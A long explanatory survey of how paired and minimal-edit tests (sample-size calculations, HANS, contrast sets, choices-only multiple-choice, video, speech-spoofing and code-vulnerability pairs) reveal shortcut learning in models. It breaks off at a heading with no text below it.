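The standard correction for grouped data multiplies the required sample size by 1 + (m − 1) × ICC (Naqvi, Divvi and colleagues, 2026, *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research*). In this formula, m is the number of observations per group, and the ICC (intracluster correlation) measures how alike observations in the same group are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. For 100 items with ten paraphrases each and an ICC of 0.5, the factor is 5.5, so the 1,000 answers carry about as much information as 182 independent ones.

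When the data are already in, a clustered standard error makes the correction directly. Miller writes it as

SE(clustered) = √(SE² + (1/n²) Σ_c Σ_i Σ_{j≠i} (s_ic − s̄)(s_jc − s̄))

where SE is the ordinary standard error, s_ic is the score on the i-th answer in group c, s̄ is the overall mean, and n is the total number of answers. The added term multiplies the deviations of every two answers in the same group. If answers in a group tend to be right or wrong together, these products are mostly positive and the standard error grows.

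The correction can be large. MGSM, a mathematics test, has 250 problems, each in ten languages, much like a set of paraphrases. With real model answers, Miller found that the clustered standard error was 1.88 times the ordinary one, so the 2,500 answers gave about as much information as 700 independent ones. On DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage, the ratio was 3.05. To compare two edits, one calculates the difference for each answer, then clusters those differences by item. *evalci* (2026), a Python library, does both steps. One can also estimate the error by repeatedly drawing random samples from the data, as long as each draw takes whole questions with all their paraphrases. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses this method.

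If all items share one instruction, such as "Answer with one word", the result depends partly on that wording, and adding more items with the same instruction will not average out its effect. Messing (2026) points out that ordinary confidence intervals leave out this variation (*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*). As the test grows, the intervals narrow around a figure that may be wrong, so they contain the true value less often.

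### How random edits dilute the signal

These methods make it possible to estimate how many items a test needs, and the answer is very different for targeted and random edits. Suppose that any edit, however harmless, flips a share b of a model's answers. Editing the cue flips a further share e. A random edit hits the cue with probability q, so its flip rate is

(1 − q) × b + q × (b + e) = b + qe

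A targeted edit therefore exceeds the background by e, while a random edit exceeds it by only qe. If a random edit deletes one word from a 20-word input and the cue is a single word, q is 0.05, so on average 19 of every 20 edits miss the cue and measure only the background.

To detect a difference between two flip rates p₁ and p₂ in independent groups, the number of items per group is approximately

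n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

For a 5% significance level, z₁ is 1.96, and for 80% power (an 80% chance of detecting a real difference), z₂ is 0.84. Replacing e with qe multiplies the required sample by about 1/q², so halving the difference roughly quadruples the sample.

Suppose b = 0.14 and e = 0.10. The value of e is invented, but the value of b is realistic for at least one case. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) paraphrased one sentence in each of 919 medical exam questions, and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 changed 14.1% of its answers. One group of items receives a harmless control edit that leaves the cue intact, and 14% of the answers flip. The other group receives the edit under test.

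| Chance of hitting the cue (q) | Flip rate | Excess over control | Items per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (targeted edit) | 24% | 10 points | 237 |
| 0.5 | 19% | 5 points | 860 |
| 0.2 | 16% | 2 points | 5,000 |
| 0.1 | 15% | 1 point | 19,400 |
| 0.05 | 14.5% | 0.5 points | 76,600 |

The last figure is 323 times the first rather than 400 times because a flip rate of 14.5% varies a little less from sample to sample than one of 24%. With a more typical 1,000 items per group, the targeted test would almost certainly detect the shortcut. The random test with q = 0.05 would give a significant difference about 6% of the time, compared with 5% if there were no shortcut. A null result from such a test is therefore almost no evidence about whether the model uses the cue.

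Clinical trials have the same problem when patients do not take the drug they were assigned. Penn State's course page *Adjustment Factors for Sample Size Calculations* divides the planned sample by (1 − R_O − R_I)², where R_O is the share of patients who stop the treatment and R_I is the share of the control group who start one. If 10% stop and 20% start, a trial planned with 200 patients per group needs 409 per group. *Compliance in clinical trials* (1988) reports that 30% non-compliance doubles the required sample and 40% triples it, close to the formula's factors of 2.04 and 2.78. A random edit with q = 0.05 corresponds to a trial in which 95% of the patients never take the drug.

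The calculation rests on several assumptions:

- Control, targeted and random edits all have the same background rate b. This requires edits of similar size: when Yang and colleagues had a small Llama model judge whether patients could manage at home, its flip rate rose from 6% to 14% as paraphrases changed 5% and then 60% of the text.
- A random edit that hits the cue has the same effect as a targeted one.
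- The items are independent, and the model answers each one once.
- The correct answer stays the same. For label-changing edits, one has to count errors instead of flips.

Applying both edits to the same items reduces the number of items needed. If flips under the two edits are unrelated, a single set of 237 items replaces two groups of 237. In the best case, every item that flips under the control edit also flips under the edit being tested, so the background cancels out completely. About 71 items are then enough for the targeted edit and about 1,560 for the random one, and the required sample grows as 1/q instead of 1/q². Real edits presumably fall in between, since a paraphrase and a typo will flip the model's answers on partly different items. In simulations, Yang and colleagues found that measures based on the probabilities a model assigns to its answers can detect smaller effects than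 the flip rate can.

Heavier random edits also reduce the required sample. Deleting four words out of 20 raises q to 0.2, and even if b then doubled to about 0.30, the required sample would fall to about 8,400 per group. But a sentence missing four words often has no clear correct answer, which limits how heavy the edits can be.

### When random edits do better

All of this assumes that the tester has guessed the cue. If the model relies on something else, the targeted edit has an excess of zero, and adding more items will not reveal the shortcut. The random edit still has an excess of qe. Gardner and colleagues concede that even experts' intuition will not find every gap in a dataset, and random edits have an advantage in finding the gaps nobody has thought of.

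A tester who suspects several cues can test them all, but each added test raises the risk of a false alarm. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance level by the number of tests. For 20 suspected cues, the level drops from 5% to 0.25%, and the illustration then requires about 450 items per group. Twenty targeted groups and one shared control group come to about 9,500 items. This is far fewer than the 153,000 in the two groups of the random test, so random edits are the better choice only if the true cue is missing from the list.

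Random perturbations also work well when the cue is spread across many words. If a model predicts entailment from word overlap, for example, nearly any typo or deletion in a shared word weakens the cue, so q is close to 1 and the dilution disappears. The same happens if a model relies on many separate cues, because a random edit is more likely to hit at least one of them. But it is then difficult to find a control. A paraphrase also reduces the overlap between the sentences, so it would raise the background rate and hide the effect that the test is meant to measure.

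The work needed to produce the edits matters too. Software can produce millions of random edits, whereas Gardner and colleagues estimate that 1,000 expert edits take one person about a week. At that rate, the 237 targeted edits in the illustration take a little over a day, but a harder task or a long list of cues could make random edits the better choice. Software testers have debated a similar choice for decades. In partition testing, they divide a program's possible inputs into groups and test each group, instead of drawing inputs at random. *STADS* (2018) recounts that the effectiveness of partition testing depends on how the faults are spread over the groups. According to *Program State Abstraction for Feedback-Driven Fuzz Testing using Likely Invariants* (2020), random testing becomes more efficient than systematic testing once a program exceeds a certain size, because a more effective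 systematic method also takes more work per test.

Random edits are more useful if the tester records which words each one changed. If someone later suspects a particular cue, they can compare the edits that changed it with the rest, which amounts to a targeted test. At q = 0.05, about 4,700 random edits include 237 that change the cue. That is 20 times as many edits as a targeted test needs, compared with more than 300 times as many without the records. A cue found by searching the same records needs to be confirmed on new items, because among thousands of words some will seem to matter by chance.

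## Contrast sets in language tests

Gardner and colleagues tested their method on ten existing datasets, including film reviews, reading comprehension, grammatical analysis and statements about photographs. For each, they wrote between 150 and about 1,000 edited items. They then trained one of the best models of the time on the ordinary training data and compared its scores on the original and edited test items.

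The editors were researchers who knew the dataset well and in most cases had helped create it. They did not consult a model while editing, although Gardner and colleagues say it is acceptable to try a few edits on one beforehand to decide which phenomena are worth the effort. Most edits took one to three minutes, such as changing "I felt quite sick by the end" to "I felt quite happy by the end" in a film review. Edits for grammatical analysis took 10 to 15 minutes, because few sentences allowed the desired change and the editor had to redo part of the analysis each time.

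Scores fell on all ten datasets. The table shows five of them, in per cent.

| Dataset | Task | Original items | Edited items | Contrast consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PERSPECTRUM | Does an argument support or oppose a claim? | 90.3 | 85.7 | 78.8 |
| IMDb | Is a film review positive or negative? | 93.8 | 84.2 | 77.8 |
| DROP | Questions about a passage that require counting, sorting or arithmetic | 79.9 | 54.2 | 39.0 |
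| UD English | Which word does a prepositional phrase belong to? | 64.7 | 46.0 | 17.3 |
| MC-TACO | Which answers to a question about time are plausible? | 38.0 | 14.0 | 8.0 |

The rows are not directly comparable, because the models, edits and scoring rules differ. DROP, for instance, gives partial credit for answers that overlap with the correct one.

The consistency figures are most revealing for UD English. In "They demanded talks with local US commanders", the phrase "with local US commanders" belongs to "talks". Changing it to "with great urgency" makes it belong to "demanded". Each sentence has only two reasonable options, so guessing would get both sentences right in 25% of pairs. The model was right on 64.7% of originals and 46.0% of edits, so if its errors on the two were unrelated, it would get both right in about 30% of pairs. It did so in 17.3%. Gardner and colleagues conclude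 that the model almost always chooses from the words up to "with" and ignores what follows.

The same multiplication gives 79% for IMDb and 77% for PERSPECTRUM, close to the models' measured consistency. For these two datasets, the consistency score therefore provides little evidence of a shortcut beyond the drop in accuracy.

### Shortcuts or harder items?

A drop in accuracy could also mean that the edited items are harder or have more labelling errors. To check this, Gardner and colleagues answered at least 100 original items from each of four datasets, plus one edited version of each item. Nobody answered edits they had written. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy people and models lost on the edited items.

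| Dataset | People | Model |
|---|---|---|
| IMDb | 0.4 | 9.6 |
| PERSPECTRUM | 1.2 | 4.6 |
| ROPES (applying a cause-and-effect text to a new situation) | 3.0 | 15.2 |
| Quoref (working out who or what a passage refers to) | 6.8 | 15.1 |

Extra difficulty explains almost none of the drop on IMDb but could explain nearly half of the drop on Quoref. The comparison assumes that the same edits are hard for people and models, which may not be true.

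Scores fell most on DROP, but people did not take that test. The model did best, scoring 67.5, on edits that added a reasoning step, even though an extra step should make a question harder. It scored 53.2 when the edit reversed a meaning, such as "shortest" to "longest", and 47.3 when the edit changed the order of events. In the original data, questions about which event came first usually mention the events in the same order as the passage, so a model could learn to rely on that order. The low score on reordered events is consistent with this shortcut, but it comes from only about 25 items, and the model may also have scored lower on the original versions of those questions.

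### HANS, a test for three named shortcuts

In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) started from the shortcuts instead. They named three rules that a model might learn from MultiNLI, all of which predict entailment when the hypothesis repeats material from the premise. They then built a test set, HANS, in which each rule gives the wrong answer on half of the items.

| Rule | Entailment, so the rule is right | No entailment, so the rule is wrong |
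|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap: all words of the hypothesis are in the premise | The lawyer was advised by the actor. → The actor advised the lawyer. | The doctors visited the lawyer. → The lawyer visited the doctors. |
| Subsequence: the hypothesis is an unbroken stretch of the premise | Angry tourists helped the lawyer. → Tourists helped the lawyer. | The senator near the lawyer danced. → The lawyer danced. |
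| Constituent: the hypothesis is a complete grammatical unit of the premise | Before the actor slept, the senator ran. → The actor slept. | If the actor slept, the judge saw the artist. → The actor slept. |

The MultiNLI training examples support these rules far more often than they contradict them. For the lexical overlap rule, 2,158 examples support it and 261 contradict it. The counts are 1,274 and 72 for the subsequence rule, and 1,004 and 58 for the constituent rule. About half of the 261 exceptions have a negation in the premise but not in the hypothesis, so a model could handle those by learning a second shortcut.

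For each rule, McCoy and colleagues wrote five sentence templates where the rule gives the right answer and five where it gives the wrong one, and generated 1,000 items from each template, or 30,000 in total. They chose nouns and verbs that combine plausibly, because a model could reject a hypothesis like "The book read the student" just for being absurd. They also used only verbs that appear at least 50 times in MultiNLI in the required constructions. The two halves of the test work similarly to minimal pairs, in that the cue is present in both but the correct answer differs, although most HANS items are not themselves minimal pairs.

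HANS merges "neutral" and "contradiction" into "non-entailment", so chance accuracy is 50%. McCoy and colleagues trained four models on MultiNLI. The table gives the models' accuracy in per cent, with the HANS results in the order overlap, subsequence, constituent.

| Model | MultiNLI | HANS, entailment | HANS, non-entailment |
|---|---|---|---|
| DA (has no information on word order) | 72 | 99 / 100 / 97 | 1 / 2 / 3 |
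| ESIM (reads words in sequence) | 77 | 98 / 100 / 99 | 1 / 2 / 1 |
| SPINN (uses a grammatical analysis) | 67 | 96 / 96 / 93 | 2 / 6 / 11 |
| BERT | 84 | 95 / 99 / 98 | 16 / 4 / 16 |

This pattern is much stronger evidence of a shortcut than a general drop in accuracy would be. Unfamiliar sentences or wrong labels would lower scores on both halves of the test, and a model answering at random would score around 50%. These models scored close to 100% where the rules are right and close to zero where they are wrong, as McCoy and colleagues had predicted.

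HANS is also hard for people. Crowd workers averaged 76%, even after McCoy and colleagues excluded the 105 of 200 who failed simple control questions. But they scored about the same on the entailment half (75%) as on the non-entailment half (77%). Three linguists averaged 97%.

Joshi, Pan and He's warning about unusual grammar applies to some of the HANS items, such as "The senators paid in the office danced", a type of sentence that people also misread. But BERT also scored 0% on grammatically easy items that swap subject and object, as in "The doctors visited the lawyer". Its architecture could handle the task, since BERT scored about 100% on HANS after training on similar items.

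The three rules describe BERT's behaviour only approximately, because it made exceptions for some constructions. It scored 39% on one type of overlap item, in which "The actor and the doctor saw the artist" does not entail "The actor saw the doctor". It was also right about half the time on items where a clause after "if" or "unless" need not be true.

HANS has to be paired with a second test because every HANS item contains the overlap cue. A model that always answers "entailment" therefore gets the same HANS scores as one that relies on overlap. BERT scores 84% on MultiNLI, so it can't be answering "entailment" every time, but the same can't be assumed of every model.

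### Later models on HANS

BERT still does poorly on the non-entailed lexical overlap items. In *UNMASK* (2026), a BERT model with ordinary training averaged 9.5% on them. Training it to rely less on a list of suspected shortcuts raised this to 54%, which is about chance.

Large language models do better, though unevenly. *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?* (Yuan, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) tested eight of them on 3,000 HANS items per rule and 3,000 ordinary MultiNLI items. The table shows four models' accuracy when they answered without examples or written reasoning. The HANS results are again in the order overlap, subsequence, constituent.

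| Model | MultiNLI | HANS, entailment | HANS, non-entailment |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 85.6 | 96.7 / 95.8 / 96.7 | 100.0 / 73.5 / 80.0 |
| Gemini-Pro | 76.2 | 81.3 / 88.6 / 77.9 | 97.7 / 48.6 / 47.2 |
| Llama 2 70B | 57.7 | 66.9 / 61.6 / 77.8 | 40.7 / 53.8 / 34.9 |
| Llama 2 13B | 54.3 | 99.0 / 99.7 / 95.9 | 42.2 / 6.0 / 0.8 |

GPT-4 showed no sign of using the lexical overlap rule, but it scored more than 20 points lower on non-entailed subsequences than on entailed ones. Asking it to reason step by step raised its score on non-entailed constituents from 80% to 94% but lowered its score on subsequences from 73.5% to 61.3%.

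Yuan and colleagues conclude that larger models are more prone to shortcuts unless they reason step by step. For Llama 2, this is true when the prompt includes a few solved examples. Accuracy on non-entailed subsequences then falls from 59.5% to 12.4% to 3.1% as the model grows. Without examples, the largest version does best.

ChatGLM3-6B shows why HANS needs a second test. With solved examples in the prompt, it scored 100% on all entailed items and 0% on all others, exactly as a model following the three rules would. But it got only 35.6% of the ordinary MultiNLI items right, barely more than the third it would get by always giving the same answer. It probably answered "entailment" to almost every item, regardless of word overlap.

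In the same study, Yuan and colleagues also tested the negation cue. When they added statements such as "and green is not red" to the hypothesis, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 85.6% to 54.3%. Some of that drop must be due to the added text itself, because accuracy also fell, to 67.4%, when they inserted five repetitions of an affirmative phrase such as "and red is red". For Gemini-Pro, the two kinds of addition had almost the same effect (53.1% and 56.2%), so its drop is weak evidence that it relies on the negation cue.

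A low HANS score can also mean that a model failed to identify the task from the prompt. In *Lost in Inference*, Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues (2024) tested Llama 3.1 and Mistral models before any training to follow instructions. The models did poorly without solved examples, but a single example helped considerably. High scores can mislead too, because HANS has been public since 2019 and may be in the training data. However, Madaan and colleagues searched the training data of two Llama-style models and found almost no passages matching HANS. Small models can still fail, as Gemma 3 1B did in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026), where it scored 52% overall.

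GPT-4 is several generations old, so its results do not show how current models would do. *The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model* (2025) is a newer test of the same kind, which tests models with questions about sentences that have clauses nested inside each other. A model can guess who did what from plausibility, without working out the grammar, but the guess fails when the sentence describes something implausible. On easy questions about moderately nested sentences, Claude without extended reasoning scored 84.1% when the sentence was plausible and 66.9% when it was not.

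At the deepest level of nesting, extended reasoning raised Claude's accuracy on easy questions by 49 points for implausible sentences and 14 points for plausible ones, so Claude relied less on plausibility. But Gemini and DeepSeek gained more on the plausible sentences, so reasoning can improve a model's accuracy without reducing its use of a shortcut.

### Multiple-choice questions without the question

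Language models can often pick the right answer to a multiple-choice question from the options alone, so some models may rank highly on such tests because they are good at exploiting cues in the options. Balepur and Rudinger (2024), in *Is Your Large Language Model Knowledgeable or a Choices-Only Cheater?*, tested this with pairs of questions that have identical options but different correct answers. For example, "Which of the following increases moisture?" and a question about what some aerosols block to lower temperatures both have the options "the sun" and "rain". A model that uses only the options picks the same one both times, so it gets one question in each pair right and scores 50%.

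Balepur and Rudinger found these pairs in existing tests instead of writing them. They searched 7,611 commonsense questions for pairs in which each question's right answer, or a similar one, is a wrong option for the other question. They kept only those two options. An algorithm selected as many pairs as possible without using any question twice, which gave 820 questions. People had already written both questions and treated both options as plausible, so this method avoids the work of writing edits and most of the bias that a language model might introduce. Three doctoral students compared 50 of the questions with versions that had a randomly chosen wrong option, and all three found the wrong options in the new set more plausible.

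They tested 12 open models from six families, including Llama 2, Mistral and Gemma. Many beat random guessing on the original questions when shown only the answer options, and models that ranked higher on the full test tended to be better at this. A model that owed its rank mainly to this ability should fall in the ranking on the paired questions, but none fell far.

Balepur and Rudinger measured the agreement between the two rankings with Kendall's τ:

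τ = (pairs of models in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs of models

The rank correlation was 0.88 when the prompt included five solved examples and 0.91 with ten, so only about three or four of the 66 pairs among the twelve models changed order. The paired questions have two options while the originals have up to eight, but the ranking was also similar when the models answered the same 820 questions with all their original options.

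The result supports the ranking but does not show that the shortcut had no effect on the scores. Suppose three models know the answers to 50%, 60% and 70% of a set of four-option questions. On the rest, they use cues in the options and get 40% right, compared with 25% for blind guessing. They score 70%, 76% and 82%. On the paired questions the cues are useless, so the models get half of the rest right and score 75%, 80% and 85%. The order is the same, so τ is 1, even though all three models used the shortcut when they did not know the answer. A shortcut changes the ranking only if some models depend on it much more than others. Contrast consistency would be a more direct measure, because a model that uses only the options scores zero on it.

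A model that answers correctly from the options alone does not always rely on a superficial cue. *BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a question whose options are a soda can, styrofoam plates, motor oil and medicine. A model might choose the can because it is the only drink. It might also infer that the question is about recycling, because the other three are hard to recycle, and choose the can for that reason.

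To tell these cases apart, they had GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4.5 Sonnet answer from the options alone and guess the missing question. An item counted as having a shortcut if the models chose the right answer but guessed a different question. By this measure, 21% of the items in one benchmark had shortcuts. The figure is approximate because GPT-5 compared the guessed and real questions, and it agreed with human judgements 82% of the time. The figure also measures what the models can do without the question. One would have to test them on paired questions to find out whether they use the same cues when they can read the question.

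### Contrast sets written by language models

Reusing old questions works only where suitable pairs exist. Gardner and colleagues advised against generating label-changing edits automatically, because a program that can reliably change the correct answer must usually be able to do the task already. Early systems avoided this problem by using hand-written grammatical rules, which limited the items they could edit. One such system for SNLI handled seven constructions, including passives and negation, and could transform only 19.7% of the items.

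Large language models can now do tasks like SNLI well enough to write the edits. Lin (2025), in *Enhancing NLP Robustness and Generalization through LLM-Generated Contrast Sets*, took 500 SNLI items for each of the three labels and had Gemini 1.5 Pro rewrite every hypothesis twice, once for each of the other labels. Lin prompted the model to make the smallest change that would produce the new label. This gave 3,000 edits in 90 minutes. People would need 150 hours to write that many at three minutes per edit, the time Gardner and colleagues report for PERSPECTRUM.

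Lin tested only one model, ELECTRA-small, which scored 89.0% on the ordinary SNLI test and 83.2% on the edits. Lin attributes the drop to shortcuts in the training data, but wrong labels could also have caused it. If the model understood the edits as well as the originals, wrong labels on about 7% of the edits would be enough to lower its score that much. Lin reviewed a tenth of the edits by hand and judged them reliable, but gives no error rate and decided against a further automatic check.

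The edits may not all be small, either. In a second set that Lin generated in the same way, the premise "Two kids running past a dinosaur in the woods" comes with a hypothesis about a zoo's new animatronic dinosaur. The hypothesis reads more like a new sentence than an edit, and a new sentence may lack the original's cues, in which case the test loses its main advantage over an ordinary test set.

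Using another language model to check the labels works less well than its overall agreement with human judges suggests. *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (2026) uses two sets of grammatical minimal pairs for which every individual human judgement is public. It counts a label as unsupported if no more than half of the judges preferred the sentence the benchmark marks as acceptable. Language models agreed with the human verdicts on most pairs, which is easy when most labels are sound, but they caught a smaller share of the unsupported labels than a single person did.

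As the title states, such checks also make a benchmark easier for language models, probably because the checking model tends to reject valid pairs that other language models also get wrong. In a contrast set, the rejected pairs may be the ones that would expose a shortcut.

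## Paired tests in video, audio, code and coding agents

Videos, recordings and computer programs are harder to edit by hand than sentences, so researchers usually make pairs in other ways. They may search for two clips that already match, add silence to a recording, or use the versions of a program from before and after a repair. The method affects how closely the two halves match and what a model's failure can show.

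### Similar clips with opposite answers

A model can answer many questions about a video from a single frame or from the wording of the question. *A Shortcut-Aware Video-QA Benchmark for Physical Understanding via Minimal Video Pairs* (Krojer, Komeili and colleagues, 2025) introduced MVP, a test designed to prevent this. It has 55,000 multiple-choice items from nine sources, including first-person recordings, footage of robots and psychologists' tests of intuitive physics. Each item has a partner with a similar clip, the same question and the opposite answer.

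The score, contrast consistency, is the share of pairs in which the model gets both answers right. Random guessing scores 25%, and a model that relies only on the question, or on objects visible in both clips, scores 0%.

Software matched the clips, according to the public *Leaderboard* run by Meta FAIR, the research laboratory that released the test. This makes a large benchmark practical, but two separately filmed clips rarely differ in exactly one respect. Like near minimal pairs in phonology, they may have a second difference that a model could use to pass.

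The best open model scored 40.2% when the benchmark came out. *V-JEPA-LM* (Kim, Kim and Choi, 2026) reports newer scores. In the table, "4B" and "8B" mean four and eight billion parameters.

| | Pairs with both answers right (%) |
|---|---|
| People | 92.9 |
| V-JEPA-LM, 4B and 8B | 58.1 |
| PLM-8B | 49.0 |
| V-JEPA 2 | 44.5 |
| Molmo2-8B | 43.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 41.8 |
| Random guessing | 25.0 |
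| VideoLLaMA3-2B | 23.1 |

Kim and colleagues built V-JEPA-LM, the best of these models, by adding altered clips to its training data. For example, a clip of someone opening a rice cooker shows them closing it when played backwards, so the same question has a different answer. Some of the added clips contrast possible and impossible events in a simulator. MVP also has questions about such events, so part of the gain may come from training on similar contrasts.

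A model can fail a pair because it does not detect the difference between the clips, or because it detects the difference but does not use it to answer. Kim and colleagues found the second problem with questions about playback speed. They trained a simple classifier on the output of a model's video encoder, the component that turns frames into numbers, and it identified the speed correctly 87% of the time. The complete model, trained in the usual way on captions and questions, was right 34% of the time, where chance is 33%, and gave the same answer to a clip and its re-timed version in 89% of cases.

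*How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?* (Punzo, Caselli and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result on the MVP questions about whether an event is physically plausible. A classifier trained on the output of a V-JEPA encoder got both items right in 95.0% of pairs. The simplest type of classifier did so in only 47.5%, so the information is present but not easy to extract.

Commercial models also have trouble with paired clips. *TimeBlind* (2026) tested more than 20 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on clips with the same static content that differ only in how events unfold over time. The best model told the two clips apart in 48.2% of cases, compared with 98.2% for people. Models do make some use of timing, though. In *RTime-QA* (2025), shuffling the frames cut paired accuracy from 34.1–66.8%, depending on the model, to 3.4–7.4%.

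### Starting images on either side of a tipping point

*The Flip Test* (Luo, Yu and colleagues, 2026) applies the paired design to models that generate video. It uses 300 pairs of nearly identical starting images that lead to different outcomes. In one pair, a box sticks out over the edge of a table, just far enough to fall in one image but not quite far enough in the other. The model continues each image as a video, and two language models judge what happens in it.

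The best of 11 video models, Gemini Omni Flash 1.1, got both outcomes right in 18.3% of pairs, averaged over real and simulated scenes. Guessing would give 25% if every video showed a clear outcome, but unclear videos count as wrong, so the two figures are not quite comparable. The models scored low mainly because they tend to show the same outcome in both videos of a pair. They did so in 89% of simulated pairs with clear videos.

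Luo and colleagues also tested whether the occasional changes of outcome were responses to the tipping point. They placed the object at four equally spaced positions, with the tipping point between the second and third. Only the middle step should change the outcome, so the outer two serve as controls of the same size. For all 11 models, the outcome changed about as often on the middle step as on the outer steps. The rates were within 7 percentage points of each other, and none of the differences was statistically significant. Gemini 3.6 Flash, which answered in words from the same images, changed its answer on 61% of the middle steps and 15% of the outer ones.

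The video models can often generate the right outcome when the prompt states it. With such prompts, the best model's score rose from 18.3% to 73.7%.

### Silence as a cue in speech recordings

Detectors of synthetic speech classify recordings as real or fake. Researchers often train them on data from ASVspoof, a series of public competitions. *Speech is Silver, Silence is Golden* (2021) raised the possibility that detectors had learned to use the silence at the start and end of recordings from the 2019 competition. Real recordings had longer silences than fake ones, and a model that used only the length of the opening silence performed well above chance, as *Do Layer Rankings Survive Silence Trimming?* (2026) recounts. Silence is not reliable evidence that a recording is real, because a forger can easily add it to a fake.

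Rubio, Bello and colleagues (2026), in *An Intervention-Based Framework for Shortcut Diagnosis in Spoofing Countermeasures*, set out how to test for such a shortcut. They distinguish three influences on a recording:

- Speech synthesis leaves traces in the sound itself, such as distortions from the program that produces the waveform. A detector should rely on these.
- The preparation of the files affects features such as volume and the amount of silence. These may differ between the real and fake recordings in one dataset but not in another.
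- Transmission, for example over a telephone line, affects real and fake speech alike.

In this framework, a detector has a shortcut if a feature introduced during file preparation is linked to the label in the training data, and the detector's internal representation depends on that feature even when the synthesis traces stay the same. Dataset statistics can establish the first condition, but establishing the second requires editing the files.

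Adding silence before or after the speech leaves the speech unchanged, so if the detector then makes more mistakes, lost evidence cannot be the reason. Filtering out a frequency band is ambiguous, like deleting "not" in the example of the dogs, because it may remove the cue, the synthesis traces or both.

Rubio and colleagues added four seconds of silence or noise at either end, removed frequency bands, added background noise and changed the volume. They scored each edit by the relative increase in cost, a weighted total of fakes accepted and real recordings rejected:

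δ = (cost after the edit − cost before) / cost before

The detector's threshold for calling a recording real stays fixed. This score has no chance level, since it compares each detector with itself. A δ of 0 means the edit had no effect, and a δ of 1 means the cost doubled.

The table compares two detectors trained on the 2019 data. One had standard training with added distortions, and the other had more varied training that included recordings with the silence trimmed. The edits apply to both real and fake recordings.

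| | Standard training | Training with trimmed silence |
|---|---|---|
| Cost before any edit | 0.004 | 0.203 |
| δ, silence added at the start | +63.07 | −0.11 |
| δ, silence added at the end | +43.08 | −0.19 |
| δ, frequencies below 2 kHz removed | +32.99 | +8.03 |

Adding silence hurts only the detector with standard training, while removing the low frequencies hurts both. Rubio and colleagues conclude that the detector with standard training relies on silence and that the low frequencies contain legitimate evidence. Adding silence only to the fakes raised the cost by almost the same amount as adding it to all the recordings. Nearly all the new errors are therefore fakes accepted as real, as one would expect if the detector takes long silences as a sign of real speech.

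The result for silence at the start is harder to interpret. The detectors take about four seconds of audio, so four seconds of opening silence could push almost all the speech out of the input. Rubio and colleagues do not state whether they cut recordings to length before or after adding the silence. The result for silence at the end is more reliable because the speech stays in place, and that silence still multiplied the cost by 44.

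The ratios also exaggerate the difference between the detectors, because the first one's cost starts close to zero. Adding silence at the end raises it to about 0.18. Training on trimmed recordings removed the shortcut, but the resulting detector's cost is only slightly lower, at 0.16.

Comparisons between datasets need similar caution. When Rubio and colleagues added noise to the start of the fakes, δ for the first detector was 65.95 on the 2019 data but only 0.67 on the 2021 data. They take this to suggest that silence is a less useful cue in the later dataset. But the detector's cost before the edit was much higher on the 2021 data, at 0.302. The absolute increases in cost differ much less, at about 0.26 on the 2019 data and 0.20 on the 2021 data.

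By contrast, one common type of telephone compression raised the two detectors' costs by similar proportions, 0.81 and 0.68. We would expect this from a change that makes the task harder whether or not a detector uses a shortcut.

### Code before and after a repair

When programmers fix a security flaw, the project's history keeps the vulnerable function and its patched version as a pair. *Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models* (Ding, Fu and colleagues, 2024) used such pairs in PrimeVul, a dataset of 6,968 vulnerable and 228,800 harmless functions. PrimeVul's test set contains 435 pairs whose two versions share at least 80% of their text, according to *AEGIS* (2026).

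A repair often changes code unrelated to the flaw, yet earlier datasets often labelled every function it touched as vulnerable. Ding and colleagues report that only 25 to 60% of the "vulnerable" labels in four such datasets were correct. For PrimeVul, they labelled a function vulnerable if it was the only one the repair changed or if the public record of the flaw identified it. In samples of 50 functions, these rules were correct 86% and 92% of the time, respectively.

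A model judges each version separately and gets credit only if it flags the vulnerable one and clears the patched one. It fails if it flags both, clears both or gets them the wrong way round. A model that flags functions at random with probability p gets a pair right with probability p(1 − p), which is 25% when p is 0.5 and 16% when p is 0.8.

A model can get high ordinary scores without being able to tell the versions apart. A model that calls every function harmless is right on 97% of the full dataset. On the pairs, a model that flags every function as vulnerable gets no pair right but has an F1 score of 67%. F1 combines the share of flagged functions that are vulnerable with the share of vulnerable functions that the model flags. In *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model* (2026), F1 was 29 to 59 points higher than the share of correct pairs.

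GPT-4 did no better than random guessing on the pairs in 2024, even when it reasoned step by step. Smaller and open models still score low. The 2026 comparison of scores found that 61 open models got between 0 and 27% of pairs right. In *MiST* (2026), models trained on PrimeVul's training data reached at most 21.3%.

The newest commercial models do better. In *SBVUL* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 got 84 of 200 pairs right (42%). It erred mostly by flagging both versions, as did Claude Sonnet 5.5 and DeepSeek V4.1. Qwen 3.8 tended to clear both versions instead, doing so in 107 pairs.

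These errors show excess invariance, but they do not show which cue, if any, the model relies on. A model may flag both versions because they contain the same risky-looking operation, or because it flags code whenever it is unsure. Qwen 3.8 and the other models have opposite tendencies, which suggests that some of the errors are such default answers. Some pairs may also be impossible to classify, because a function's safety can depend on code elsewhere in the program.

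A model can also label vulnerable code correctly without finding the flaw. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) points out that researchers can compare the model's explanation with the patch, which shows which code matters. In *SBVUL*, models flagged between 41.5% and 93.5% of the vulnerable functions, depending on the model, but identified the actual flaw in between 26.0% and 73.0% of them.

*TREAT* (2025) shows a model both versions in each of 200 PrimeVul pairs at once and requires a label for each. A model that always labels exactly one version vulnerable then has a 50% chance of guessing both labels correctly. It could also use a new shortcut, such as picking the version with fewer safety checks as the vulnerable one.

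### Unit tests that contradict the instructions

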